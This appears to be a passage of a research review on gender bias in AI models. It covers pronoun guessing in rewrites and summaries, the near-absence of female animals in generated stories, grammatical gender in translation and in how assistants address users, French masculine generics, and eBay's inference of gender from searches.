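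Pandey and colleagues also asked the same model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. It made up an answer to 69% of them instead of pointing out the false premise, compared with 26% for Gemma and less for the other two models. An ambiguous pronoun is a different problem, but a model that makes up answers this often might well also pick a person when the text doesn't make clear who is meant.

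Developers can catch some made-up answers by generating several answers to the same question and withholding them if they differ. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, this method reduced confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%. It would probably help less with pronouns, because a stereotype can produce the same guess every time. The chatbots in the 2023 test gave the same answer on all three attempts in 90% of cases.

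### Apple's response and later models

Apple does not appear to have responded publicly to AI Forensics' findings, but it did respond to an earlier complaint about the same feature. In December 2024, the BBC objected to a summary of its news containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple promised to label the summaries more clearly as AI-generated, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, and then turned them off for news apps but not for personal messages.

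Apple has since replaced the model twice, and lists separate versions for releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0 of its operating systems. Release 26.4 came out on March 24, 2026, as applech2 (2026) reports, nearly six weeks after AI Forensics published its results. Apple told developers that the new model was better at following instructions and advised them to test their prompts again.

In June 2026, Apple announced its next 3-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core. Human graders preferred its answers to the 2025 model's on 45.6% of prompts, and the older model's on 23.3%. The announcement lists avoiding stereotypes among Apple's principles, but gives no results for bias or ambiguous pronouns. Nobody appears to have repeated AI Forensics' test on either newer model. Better instruction-following could help if developers told the model to leave unclear pronouns as they are. This simple change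 could be tested on the same 70,000 messages.

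## Rewrites and stories: people whose gender is never stated

AI Forensics gave Apple's model messages containing a "he" or "she" that could refer to either of two people. Many other texts contain no gendered word for a person. If a user asks for a more formal version of a note about "the social worker" that doesn't state the person's gender, a faithful rewrite won't state it either. In a story about a talking bear, the bear has no gender until someone invents one. Models add genders in both tasks. The usual remedy is neutral wording, which suits the note better than the story.

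### 640 short texts

Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, measured how often models add or change a person's gender when they rewrite a text. All four researchers work at Apple, though they tested models from OpenAI and Google. A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the 640 texts, which are mostly messages, emails and notes and average 66 words. The texts vary in three ways:

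| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| How the text refers to its main person | A name (200 texts), an occupation (180), a title such as "Mrs." (130) or a family term such as "husband" (130) |
| The gender people associate with that word | Male ("doctor"), female ("nurse") or neither ("artist") |
| The pronoun for that person | "He", "she", "they" or none |

Some of the occupations go against the stereotype, such as a firefighter referred to as "she". The names, titles and family terms never conflict with the pronoun, because the writers found combinations such as "mom" with "he" confusing.

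In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it more humorous, for a total of 2,560 rewrites. A rewrite could keep the original pronouns, drop them or use "they". The researchers counted it as *gendering* if it added "he" or "she" for a person who had neither, and as *misgendering* if it changed a gendered word to a different gender.

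### What the models added

When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, both models often added a gendered pronoun. The added pronoun matched the gender people associate with the noun, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns with no such association, such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

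In a post about the study, Kotek writes that models have become less likely to misgender people but much more likely to assign them a gender. The study supports the contrast between the two kinds of text, but it can't show a change over time because it tested both models in the same month.

In one text, a social worker visits to discuss money for making the house more accessible for the writer's grandmother. The text never uses a pronoun for the social worker. In its humorous version, Gemini wrote that the "Accommodation Inspector General graced us with her presence", and later called the visitor "the nice lady". The joke relied on the grand title and would have worked as well with "graced us with a visit", which doesn't specify a gender.

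The addition fits the stereotype, because people associate social work with women. But the original also contains "her", referring to the grandmother, and Kotek and colleagues noticed in other texts that models can confuse the genders of two people. This example alone can't show whether the model stereotyped the social worker or made that kind of mistake. The better evidence for stereotyping is that the added pronouns matched stereotypes across many nouns.

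The models made the most errors with titles and family terms, but some of these errors are debatable. The study counts it as an error when a rewrite calls someone's husband "he" and the original had no pronoun, though few readers would call that a guess. In a clearer case, the writer used "they" throughout for a Mrs. Thompson. GPT-4o's news version replaced the writer's choice with "she" everywhere except inside a quotation.

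Occupations caused the fewest errors. Kotek and colleagues suggest this is because developers have trained their models to avoid this kind of bias mainly on occupations, which most existing tests use. That is plausible, but "husband" is also a much stronger sign of gender than "nurse", as Kotek acknowledges, so some of the difference would exist without that training.

### When the person is the writer

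The models also assigned a gender to the writers of some texts. One writer described being warned by a park warden after straying onto national park land while hunting. GPT-4o rewrote this as a news story that began with a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. In another rewrite, a barber's customer had "his hair and beard" trimmed.

Mentioning a partner had a similar effect. When a writer said that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini called Emma "his partner". A writer who was about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife" was described as "an honest man". According to Kotek, the models sometimes took a mention of a husband to mean that the writer was a woman. In one case, they did the same with a named person. The text had Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", although Eli is usually a man's name.

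People often ask assistants to rewrite their own messages, so the writer in these examples may well be the user. If so, the model has inferred the user's gender from a hobby or a partner and put its guess into the text. A woman who hunts would probably notice "himself" in a short message about her own day, and more easily than a wrong guess about a stranger, but she might miss it in a long document.

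A stated gender in her profile could correct this mistake, but only if she wrote the text. If she pasted in a message from her brother, the same profile could lead the model to call him "she". The models in this study had no information about the user, so the results don't show whether they would have used a profile correctly in either case. They could also have avoided the problem without a profile by writing a sentence that needs no pronoun, such as "A warden warned a local hunter".

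Such errors were uncommon. Together with several other kinds that the study had not set out to measure, they made up 2.2% of the data, or about 56 rewrites. The share among third-person rewrites alone is probably higher, because a news report has to put the writer in the third person, while a humorous version can usually keep the word "I", which doesn't indicate gender. The models sometimes avoided guessing the writer's gender. GPT-4o turned another writer with a future wife into a "local resident" announcing "their engagement", and Gemini described a customer buying a gift for "their husband".

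### Meeting summaries in 27 languages

Written instructions can make a model less likely to add a gender that the text doesn't state. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) wrote such instructions, which they call guardrails, for 42 languages and dialects. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, started from the company's style guides and revised them after consulting ten native speakers of each language. The guardrails mostly recommend neutral wording that sounds natural in the language. The German version also includes an instruction to use a real person's preferred pronouns.

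The researchers tested the guardrails on summaries of invented meetings in 27 of the languages, including Arabic, Welsh, Japanese, Finnish and English. GPT-4o wrote 20 transcripts per language, and native speakers corrected them. The scenarios specified a gender for some participants but not for others. GPT-4o then summarised each transcript twice, once with the guardrail for that language and once without it.

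Three native speakers of each language judged the summaries. They recorded a *gender assumption* if a summary gave someone a gender without evidence in the transcript, and a *gender mistake* if it contradicted a gender the transcript gave. They also rated overall quality from 0 to 2, ignoring problems with gender.

| Average across languages | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
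| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The 70% is probably far too high for ordinary meeting summaries, because the prompt in both conditions told GPT-4o to "Name and specify the gender of all participants first". When someone's gender was unclear, the model had to guess or say that it didn't know. This makes the fall to 24% more impressive, because the guardrail had to counteract that instruction.

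Gender assumptions fell in nearly every language, but gender mistakes fell in only about half. Mistakes increased slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and sharply in Russian. Each language had 20 transcripts, so one summary changes the rate by five percentage points, and the small increases may be due to chance.

A company that checked its guardrails only with an automatic judge could miss such failures. When GPT-4o judged the same summaries, it found fewer mistakes in Russian, Spanish, Hungarian and Ukrainian, where people had found more. Kotek and colleagues had similar trouble with the model they used to label pronouns in the rewrites. It did worst on texts with no pronoun for the main person, so they checked its labels by hand.

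### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Neutral wording has a drawback in fiction that could not be seen in these summaries. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in up to three sentences. In one version, a bear says "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and how random the model's word choices were. They collected 23,800 stories and inferred each animal's gender from the pronouns used for it.

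Overall, 57% of the animals were "it" or had no pronoun, 41% were male and 2% were female. The researchers compared this with an earlier survey in *Bears Will Be Boys* (Walsh, Samora and colleagues, 2025), which gave about 1,300 people nearly the same opening. The respondents were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, so they may not be typical, and their animals went only to the river. The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the female share of the animals that had a gender.

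| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
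| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but that figure compares the models' stories in all four places with people's stories about the river. In river stories alone, the models were nearly five times less likely to do so. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in those stories, so their lean towards males is in the ratio of male to female characters, not in the number of males.

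More than half of the female characters were cats. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories, but only 43 rabbits, 19 dogs and 8 bears were female. By comparison, people made 15% of their rabbits, 13% of their dogs and 11% of their bears female. The share of female animals is higher in popular children's books. Walsh and colleagues found that 31% of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 of these books were "she" and 66% were "he".

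The differences between models also matter for the rewriting study, which tested only two. Kotek writes that reviewers asked for more models and prompts, and is confident that the results would be the same. In animal stories, however, the results differ between models, with the share of male characters ranging from 12% to 65%.

### Did training towards neutrality remove them?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train their models to use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Walsh, the study's senior author, says in a University of Washington press release (2026) that in doing so the companies have "basically erased female animal characters".

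The results for cats and birds fit this hypothesis. When people gave an animal a gender, these two were the most likely to be female, and the models most often left them neutral. In the river stories, the models avoided a gender for 89% of cats and 99% of birds, compared with 53% and 64% in the survey. If training replaces "she" with "it" more often than it replaces "he", female characters will become neutral more often than male ones.

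Neutral wording that replaced both genders equally would not have this effect. Suppose a model began with the same proportions as the people in the survey, and training then raised its neutral share from 46.7% to the 65.6% that the models reached in the river stories. Gendered animals would fall from 53.2% of the stories to 34.4%, or about 65% of their earlier number:

- male: 39.8% × 0.65 ≈ 26%
- female: 13.4% × 0.65 ≈ 9%

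The models made 32% of the animals male and 3% female. Either the neutral wording replaced far more females than males, or the models leaned towards males before any such training.

Other results count against the hypothesis. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o, and its neutral share is 24 percentage points lower. If neutrality had removed female characters, GPT-5.1 should have more of them, but its female share is 1 point lower and its male share is 25 points higher. OLMo 3, the most neutral model, has the most even split between male and female characters. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these six do not follow the one the hypothesis predicts.

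The models may also write "it" because English speakers often call animals "it", as 17% of the people in the survey did. Walsh and colleagues note that avoiding a gender is easier in a few sentences than in a whole book.

Comparing different stages of the same model would test this hypothesis directly. OLMo 3 is open, and Finkley and colleagues tested only the version trained to follow instructions. The opening is an unfinished sentence, so a base model can continue it too. If the hypothesis is right, the base model will write "she" more often than the version they tested, and "it" will replace "she" during post-training. If the base model's animals are also only about 3% female, the cause lies in the text it learned from.

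Finkley and colleagues did not try the same opening with human characters, for whom "it" is not an option. In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) had 12 models, including GPT-4o, invent human characters from a job, a personality trait or a motto. The models wrote more women than men, and the men mostly had stereotypically male jobs or traits. So the models do not avoid female characters in general. Developers may have corrected an older male lean in human characters but not in animals, although Pikuliak says it is unclear which stage of training caused the female lean.

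### When neutral wording hides a skew

Neutral wording is accurate in a rewrite or a summary. The model doesn't know the social worker's gender, so leaving it out avoids a false statement. A bear in a new story has no existing gender, so the model can't get it wrong. Any one story about a male or neutral bear is fine, and the lack of female bears shows only across thousands of stories. Pikuliak argues that training for harmlessness can miss this kind of imbalance because it usually judges a model's answer to one prompt at a time.

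Finkley and colleagues recommend training models to spread genders more evenly among invented characters. This makes sense for the bear but not for the social worker, because a randomly chosen gender would be as unfounded as a stereotyped one.

Models can also apply neutral wording unevenly. In a few of the ProText rewrites, a model changed "he" to "they", for instance for a florist and a hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the job's stereotype or the job had no stereotype, and they saw no case in which a model replaced a female florist's "she". The study's rules allow "they" in any rewrite, so its error rates do not include these changes. There are too few examples to say how common this is, but if it happened often, the gendered pronouns that remained would match stereotypes more closely.

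Besides leaving out women, the models used "they" for a single animal in only two of the 23,800 animal stories, while about 3% of people did so, according to the University of Washington.

A model can avoid gender often and still make nearly all its gendered animals male. Mistral Medium avoided gender 72% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 33%, so Mistral looks better on that measure alone. But of the about 1,180 animals Mistral gave a gender, only nine were female, all cats. OLMo 3 avoided gender even more often than Mistral, and 22% of its gendered animals were female, close to the 25% in people's stories. An instruction to use neutral wording can therefore either remove a skew or hide it. To tell which has happened, a developer has to count how often the model still chooses a gender and how many of those choices are male or female.

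## Languages whose grammar requires a gender for the user

In English, "I" and "you" are the same for any gender, so an assistant can address a user, or draft a message in the user's voice, without knowing their gender. In many other languages, the words around "I" and "you" change with the person's gender. In Spanish, "I am delighted" is *estoy encantado* for a man and *estoy encantada* for a woman. In French, "you are tired" is *tu es fatigué* to a man and *tu es fatiguée* to a woman. Hebrew verbs also change, so "I love language" has two versions. In Arabic, a suffix can show the gender of the person addressed.

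This feature is called *grammatical gender*. It also applies to things (the French word for "chair" is feminine), but the words that describe people are the ones that cause difficulty for an assistant. Three billion people speak languages with grammatical gender, according to Android Developers' guide *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender*.

### Where neutral wording runs out

Only some sentences in these languages require a gender for the speaker. In Italian, a man and a woman would say "I started my own company when I was 18" in the same words, but "I gave up" is *mi sono arreso* for a man and *mi sono arresa* for a woman. Both examples come from *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), which covers 30 European languages and classes 20 of them as gendered in this way.

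The difference between masculine and feminine forms can also show only in writing or only in speech. The French words for "tired", *fatigué* (masculine) and *fatiguée* (feminine), sound the same, so an assistant has to choose between them only when it writes. The reverse can happen in Arabic, because writers usually leave out short vowels. "You played" is *la'ibta* to a man and *la'ibti* to a woman, but both are usually spelled the same way.

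Rewording can sometimes avoid the need to choose a gender. The Android Developers guide gives the example of telling French users that they have subscribed to a service. *Vous êtes abonné* addresses a man and *vous êtes abonnée* a woman, while *abonnement activé* ("subscription enabled") works for everyone. The guide warns that the neutral version changes the tone because it no longer addresses the user directly. This may be acceptable in a single notification, but an assistant that avoided every gendered adjective in a long conversation about someone's health or job would probably sound stiff.

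### "He said" and "She said" in 2019

Translation software developers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. In March 2019, Google Translate gave "I work as a doctor" a masculine verb in Hebrew and "I work as a nurse" a feminine one. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019), in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to override such defaults by stating the speaker's gender. They put "He said:" or "She said:" before a sentence, ran it through Google Translate, and deleted the translated prefix. The method works if the system recognises that "I" refers to the "he" or "she" before it.

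They tried one sentence in each of ten languages:

| Language | English sentence | Form after "He said" | Form after "She said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | I am nice | Masculine | Feminine |
| Spanish | I am delighted | Masculine | Feminine |
| French | I am patient | Masculine | Feminine |
| Italian | I am beautiful | Masculine | Feminine |
| Romanian | I am patient | Masculine | Feminine |
| Polish | I am nice | Masculine | Feminine |
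| Catalan | I am rich | Masculine | Masculine |
| Portuguese | I was called | Masculine | Masculine |
| Russian | I wrote a message | Masculine | Masculine |
| Czech | I gave her the flower | Feminine | Feminine |

The system produced the right pair in six languages, the masculine twice in three and the feminine twice in one. This is an early example of a stated gender failing to override a default, but it is weak evidence about the individual languages. All six successes have the form "I am" plus an adjective, and three of the four failures do not, so the type of sentence may have mattered more than the language. The Czech sentence also contains "her", which may have misled the system about who was speaking.

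In a larger test, Moryossef and colleagues compared Google's Hebrew translations of 1,244 sentences from a Sarah Silverman stand-up show with the show's Hebrew subtitles. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The translations scored 18.7 with nothing added, 20.8 with "She said" and 21.0 with "She said to them", which also indicated that she was addressing several people.

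"He said" also raised the score, to 19.2, so the added information can't account for the whole gain of 2.3 points. The researchers suspect that the word "said" made the translations more conversational. The 1.6-point difference between "She said" and "He said" is a better measure of what the right gender contributed. Even with "She said", Google Translate used feminine verbs less often than the subtitles did.

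Rowe and colleagues used almost the same method in 2025 to build a set of test sentences. They put "The man said" or "The woman said" before each English sentence and had Google translate both versions into the 20 gendered languages. If the two translations were identical, they labelled the sentence neutral. Professional translators who checked samples agreed with the gender labels 94.5% of the time. If Google had often used the masculine in both versions, the translators would have found many "neutral" sentences that were really masculine. So the method probably works better now than in 2019, although the researchers had already discarded poor translations, and many of the remaining sentences needed no gendered forms.

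### Two people need four translations

For some English sentences, such as "I am a doctor", Google Translate offers both a masculine and a feminine translation, but only in certain languages, including Spanish. This works well when a request is about one person and doesn't indicate that person's gender, because the user can pick a version.

Offering one masculine and one feminine translation is not enough when a sentence involves two people whose genders are unknown. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (Alhafni, Obeid and Habash, 2022) gives the example "I am a doctor and you are a nurse", which Google translated into Arabic with a male doctor and a female nurse. Either person could be a man or a woman, so there are four possible translations. For *n* people of unknown gender, there are 2ⁿ.

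Asking about each person separately takes only *n* choices for *n* people. Apple's Translate app has a feature like this for translations from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese. According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, users can select the gender of an ambiguous word, such as "nurse".

The same difficulty arises when an assistant drafts a message. If a woman wants to tell her landlord in Arabic that she is pleased and hopes he or she is well, the assistant may need both her gender and the landlord's, but her profile can supply only hers.

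### Rewriting Arabic to fit both people

Alhafni and colleagues' web tool lets the user state a gender for the speaker, the listener or both. Their example "I am glad to know you", addressed to several people, shows why it needs to treat them separately:

| | To men or a mixed group | To women |
|---|---|---|
| A man says | *ana sa'id bi-ma'rifatikum* | *ana sa'id bi-ma'rifatikunna* |
| A woman says | *ana sa'ida bi-ma'rifatikum* | *ana sa'ida bi-ma'rifatikunna* |

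The speaker's gender changes the word for "glad", and the listeners' gender changes the ending that means "you". Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, describe how the underlying system makes these changes:

1. The system receives an Arabic sentence and the genders that the user has chosen. If the user typed English, Google Translate first produces the Arabic.
2. A classifier labels each word as masculine, feminine or neither, and as referring to the speaker or the listener. It labels the main part of a word and any attached pronoun separately, because they can refer to different people.
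3. The system keeps the words that already fit the user's choices and looks for another form of those that don't. It first consults word pairs from its training data, then a rule-based program that generates Arabic word forms. If neither recognises the word, a neural network spells out a new form letter by letter.
4. These methods can suggest several forms, so a language model scores each complete sentence and the system returns the likeliest one.

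On the test sentences, 88.9% of the changes the system made were correct (its *precision*), and it made 86.7% of the changes it should have made (its *recall*). The researchers combine the two in a score that gives more weight to precision, so that a wrong change costs more than a missed one:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall) ≈ 88.4%

In a separate development set, 5.5% of the rewritten sentences contained an error. About two thirds of these errors came from the classifier in step 2, even though it labelled 98.9% of words correctly. The sentences averaged about seven words, so the classifier had several chances to make a mistake in each one.

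The table shows the system's error rate for each pair of genders, calculated from the researchers' counts. It also shows how closely Google's translations of the test sentences matched human ones, before and after rewriting.

| Speaker and listener | Sentences with an error | Google Translate (BLEU) | After rewriting (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 4.0% | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 4.2% | 13.15 | 13.64 |
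| Man to woman | 7.2% | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 6.7% | 10.96 | 13.23 |

Google's translations were closest to the version for two men and furthest from the version for two women. Rewriting reduced the gap between the two from 2.63 points to 0.48, almost entirely by improving the versions that included a woman. Alhafni and colleagues write that errors increase whenever a feminine target is added, but their counts suggest that the listener's gender matters far more than the speaker's. Making the speaker a woman barely changed the error rate, while making the listener a woman raised it by more than half.

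The system handles only masculine and feminine forms, and it doesn't change words about third parties. In its training data, a speaker of either gender can say "my husband", so unlike the models in the ProText study, the system doesn't assume from the phrase that the speaker is a woman.

### Masculine generics in French answers

Grammatical gender also affects answers that have nothing to do with the user. In French, *les étudiants* can mean male students or students in general. The second use is a *masculine generic*, a masculine word for a mixed group or for someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. In *Man Made Language Models*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) measured how often models use masculine generics when answering ordinary instructions.

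The researchers took instructions from four French datasets: questions that Wikipedia users asked each other, conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project, a French translation of conversations released by Anthropic, and instructions generated by GPT-3.5. After removing instructions about particular people, they gave six models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3) 10,000 instructions without a masculine generic and 4,556 that contained one. The first group includes "How do some medications cause weight gain?" The second includes a question about how to become a lifeguard, which uses the masculine *sauveteur*.

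| Share of answers containing | Instruction without a masculine generic | Instruction with one |
|---|---|---|
| A masculine generic, all answers | 27.57% | 78.55% |
| A masculine generic, answers that mention people | 69–76% | 92–96% |
| An inclusive form, such as "he or she" | 0.1–0.9% | 0.4–2.1% |
| A neutral word, such as *personne* | 9–13% | 11–20% |

The 27.57% figure is low mainly because many answers don't mention people at all. Those that do usually use a masculine generic. An answer about becoming a *sauveteur* will naturally repeat the word, which makes the jump to 78.55% less surprising. The study didn't test whether the models would switch to feminine forms if a woman asked how to become a *sauveteuse*.

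The models wrote much as French speakers do. Masculine generics appeared in 31% of the Wikipedia users' answers and 23% of the OpenAssistant volunteers' answers, and in about 73% of each group's answers that mentioned people. The case for changing the models' default therefore depends on how that default affects readers. Doyen and Todirascu cite an experiment by Gygax and colleagues (2008) in which French and German speakers tended to take masculine plurals to mean men, even for jobs that people associate with women. English speakers relied on the stereotype for each job, since the English nouns gave no such cue.

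The count may include some words that aren't generic, because *homme* ("man"), which often refers only to men, is among the most frequent nouns on the researchers' list. Llama used forms that cover both genders in one word, such as *vendeur(euse)* for a salesperson, more often than the other models, but it sometimes built them incorrectly or applied them to things. Doyen and Todirascu report that Schmidt and Hess (2026) got substantially more neutral and mixed forms from models in German by telling them to use gender-neutral language.

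### How do current assistants address their users?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured which gendered forms current assistants use to address a user whose gender they don't know, or whether they switch after learning it. Users often reveal their gender without meaning to. For example, someone who types *estoy cansada* ("I am tired") has used a feminine form, which the assistant only has to match.

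The nearest evidence comes from sentences with "I". Rowe and colleagues gave 24 open-weight models pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" is *som emotívny* for a man and *som emotívna* for a woman. Every model leaned more towards the masculine for sentences that fit stereotypes of men. The strongest stereotypes were that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional, and that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat.

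A model that followed these probabilities when drafting a woman's job application might use masculine forms in a sentence about leading a team and feminine forms in one about caring for colleagues. Larger models stereotyped more, probably because they are better at learning patterns in text, and training models to follow instructions did not consistently reduce the stereotyping. But none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the test measured probabilities, not the text a model would write for a user.

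An assistant also has to use gendered forms for itself. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that used Urdu written in Latin letters. Its designers hadn't given it a gender, but it used *karungi*, the feminine form of "I will do". One participant, who had hesitated because she didn't know the chatbot's gender, felt more comfortable once she thought it was female. The topic of menstrual health may have prompted the feminine form, although the study doesn't establish this.

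### Phones already store the answer

Apple and Google have both built grammatical gender settings into their phones' software. Apple's *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement* (2023), a talk for developers, explains that iPhone users can choose how the system addresses them. If a woman chooses feminine forms in Spanish, the phone greets her in the feminine. Apple began with Spanish in 2021, added French, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese in 2022, and German and European Portuguese in 2023. Apple's *TermOfAddress* documentation lists masculine, feminine and neutral options but notes that some languages don't have all of them.

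Since Android 14, apps can ask users which grammatical gender they prefer and save the answer. The app's developer writes a version of each message for each gender, plus a default for users who haven't chosen. A note in Android's source code, *Update system grammatical gender API docs*, by Annemarie Apple, also describes a preference that applies to all "privileged" apps and is stored in an encrypted file.

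It is unclear whether any assistant uses these settings. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, Siri takes the user's name, address, relationships and other information from their contact card. That card can also hold pronouns, but the guide's page on Siri settings mentions neither pronouns nor a form of address. The new Siri AI is available only in English at first, so it doesn't yet have to address users in Spanish. Other companies' assistants can't rely on the card for pronouns, because Apple says it doesn't share them with outside developers (9to5Mac, 2024).

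An assistant would also have to use the setting differently than a phone does. Phones choose between prewritten messages or change words that developers marked. A language model writes new sentences, so it would need the preference in its context, for example as "Use feminine forms for the user". Users can already put such a line in their custom instructions.

This preference is narrower than a stated gender, which is an advantage if the model uses it only for grammar, but the model could still infer more about the user from it. When Rowe and colleagues put "The man said" or "The woman said" before sentences about romantic relationships, Google's translations into some languages changed the partner's gender so that the couple became heterosexual.

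## Shopping searches at eBay: account profile against search history

Online shops store customers' genders and could use them to guess what a customer wants to buy. Shoppers often type just "boots" or "watch", without specifying men's, women's or children's. *IntentTune* (Aiyappa, Khan and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well eBay could infer the missing gender from what it knows about the shopper. The gender on the account was no more useful than the habits of shoppers in general, but a month of the shopper's own searches nearly doubled the accuracy.

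### Three ways to interpret "boots"

eBay already has a classifier that labels each search as male, female, unisex or unspecified. It works from the words alone, so it labels "boots" unspecified. For searches like this, Aiyappa and colleagues, who all work at eBay, compared three sources of information.

*Overall demand* is what shoppers in general want. A model trained on eBay's past searches predicts the most likely section of the shop for a search, and the section's name indicates the gender. For example, the model places "dell shirt" under men's T-shirts, so the default answer is male. Demand can reflect stereotypes. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) found that search suggestions on two shopping sites often attached a gender to children's products, and that the suggestions still contained stereotypes about toys.

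The *account profile* contains the gender and broad age group that the shopper gave when signing up. A language model receives these along with the search and a definition of each label, then chooses a label.

In the *search history* version, the same language model receives one month of the shopper's searches instead of the profile. The researchers included only past searches that eBay's classifiers had labelled with high confidence. If someone has been looking for girls' shoes, the model can infer that "boots" means girls' boots.

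The researchers paired each of 30 fashion searches with no clear gender with each of 30 users who searched often. Annotators used the user's profile, past searches and chosen filters to judge which gender fit each of the 900 pairs. They chose male for 354 pairs, female for 183 and unisex for one, and could not determine a gender for the other 362.

| Source | Correct answers | How often the method named a gender | Pairs it left unspecified |
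|---|---|---|---|
| Overall demand | 38.7% | 76.56% | 211 |
| Account profile | 38.7% | 86.44% | 122 |
| Search history | 74.1% | 75.44% | 221 |

Both 38.7% results are lower than the scores from labelling every pair "unspecified" (40.2%) or every pair "male" (39.3%). The profile did score slightly higher than demand on F1 averaged across the labels (0.38 against 0.33).

For age, neither search history nor the profile did better than answering "adult" every time, which would have been right for 84.7% of pairs. Search history gave the right age group for 83.3% and the profile for 65.0%. The case for using search history therefore rests mainly on the gender results.

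### Naming a gender when nothing settles it

One reason for the profile's poor score is that the model nearly always named a gender when it had one on file. It left only about 122 pairs unspecified, although the annotators had found no determinable gender in 362. Even if all 122 were among those 362, the model named a gender for the rest:

362 − 122 = 240

So at least 240 answers, or 27% of the total, were wrong because the model named a gender where the annotators could not determine one. The same calculation gives at least 141 such answers (16%) for search history and at least 151 (17%) for demand.

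If four accounts had no gender on file and the model assigned a gender to every other user, 30 searches per user would give 120 unspecified pairs, close to the actual 122. But Aiyappa and colleagues do not report how many profiles included a gender.

Over-commitment doesn't explain the whole gap. With the profile, the model got about 348 pairs right. Even if all of these were among the 538 pairs with a determinable gender, it would have been right on only 65% of those. With the search history, it got about 667 pairs right. At most 221 of those answers were "unspecified", so it gave the right gender for at least 446 of the 538, or 83%. Most of its 233 errors with the search history were guesses about pairs it should have marked "unspecified".

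A guess that counts as wrong in this test might still suit the shopper. Someone who types "boots" usually has a wearer in mind, and "unspecified" means only that the annotators couldn't tell who it was. Some of the 240 guesses would have been right by luck. But IntentTune's answer affects which products the search retrieves, not just their order, so a wrong guess could remove the right boots from the results. Answering "unspecified" does fairly little harm, because a results page has room for both men's and women's boots.

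Models sometimes add a gender less readily. Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, examined 50,000 eBay descriptions from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and one of eBay's own. Only 43 of the GPT-3.5 descriptions and 45 of the eBay model's assumed a gender for an ungendered product, for instance by associating household items with women or tools with men. Each set of 50,000 also includes gendered products, so the rate among ungendered ones is somewhat higher.

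The task probably accounts for much of the difference. A model can describe a microwave without referring to gender, whereas IntentTune prompts the model for a gender, with "unspecified" as an option. But models sometimes assign a gender without being prompted for one. According to *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (2025), GPT-4o and Grok often did so when describing fashion images, although the prompts contained no gender cues. Microsoft's Copilot was more often neutral.

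### Buying for someone else

A man may be shopping for his daughter, his wife or himself, and his profile is the same each time. In *When relevance is not Enough* (2014), a study of online fashion, one shopper said she would choose classic styles for herself but "something more fun or cute" for her young niece. Both are female, so knowing the wearer's gender would not have been enough to find the right clothes.

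People also buy things for themselves that stereotypes assign to the other gender. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) gave five models the Amazon purchases of about 3,450 Americans who did not share their accounts, and asked whether each buyer was male or female. The models had an average of 272 purchases per person, yet their F1 scores were only 0.67 to 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

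Stereotypes caused some of these errors. One model took tooth whitener and skin cleanser as signs of a female buyer, although 17.2% of the men had bought such products. But if purchases are a weak guide to the buyer's gender, gender is also a weak guide to what someone will buy. Gender is probably a better guide for clothes and shoes than for the books and phone cases in an Amazon order history.

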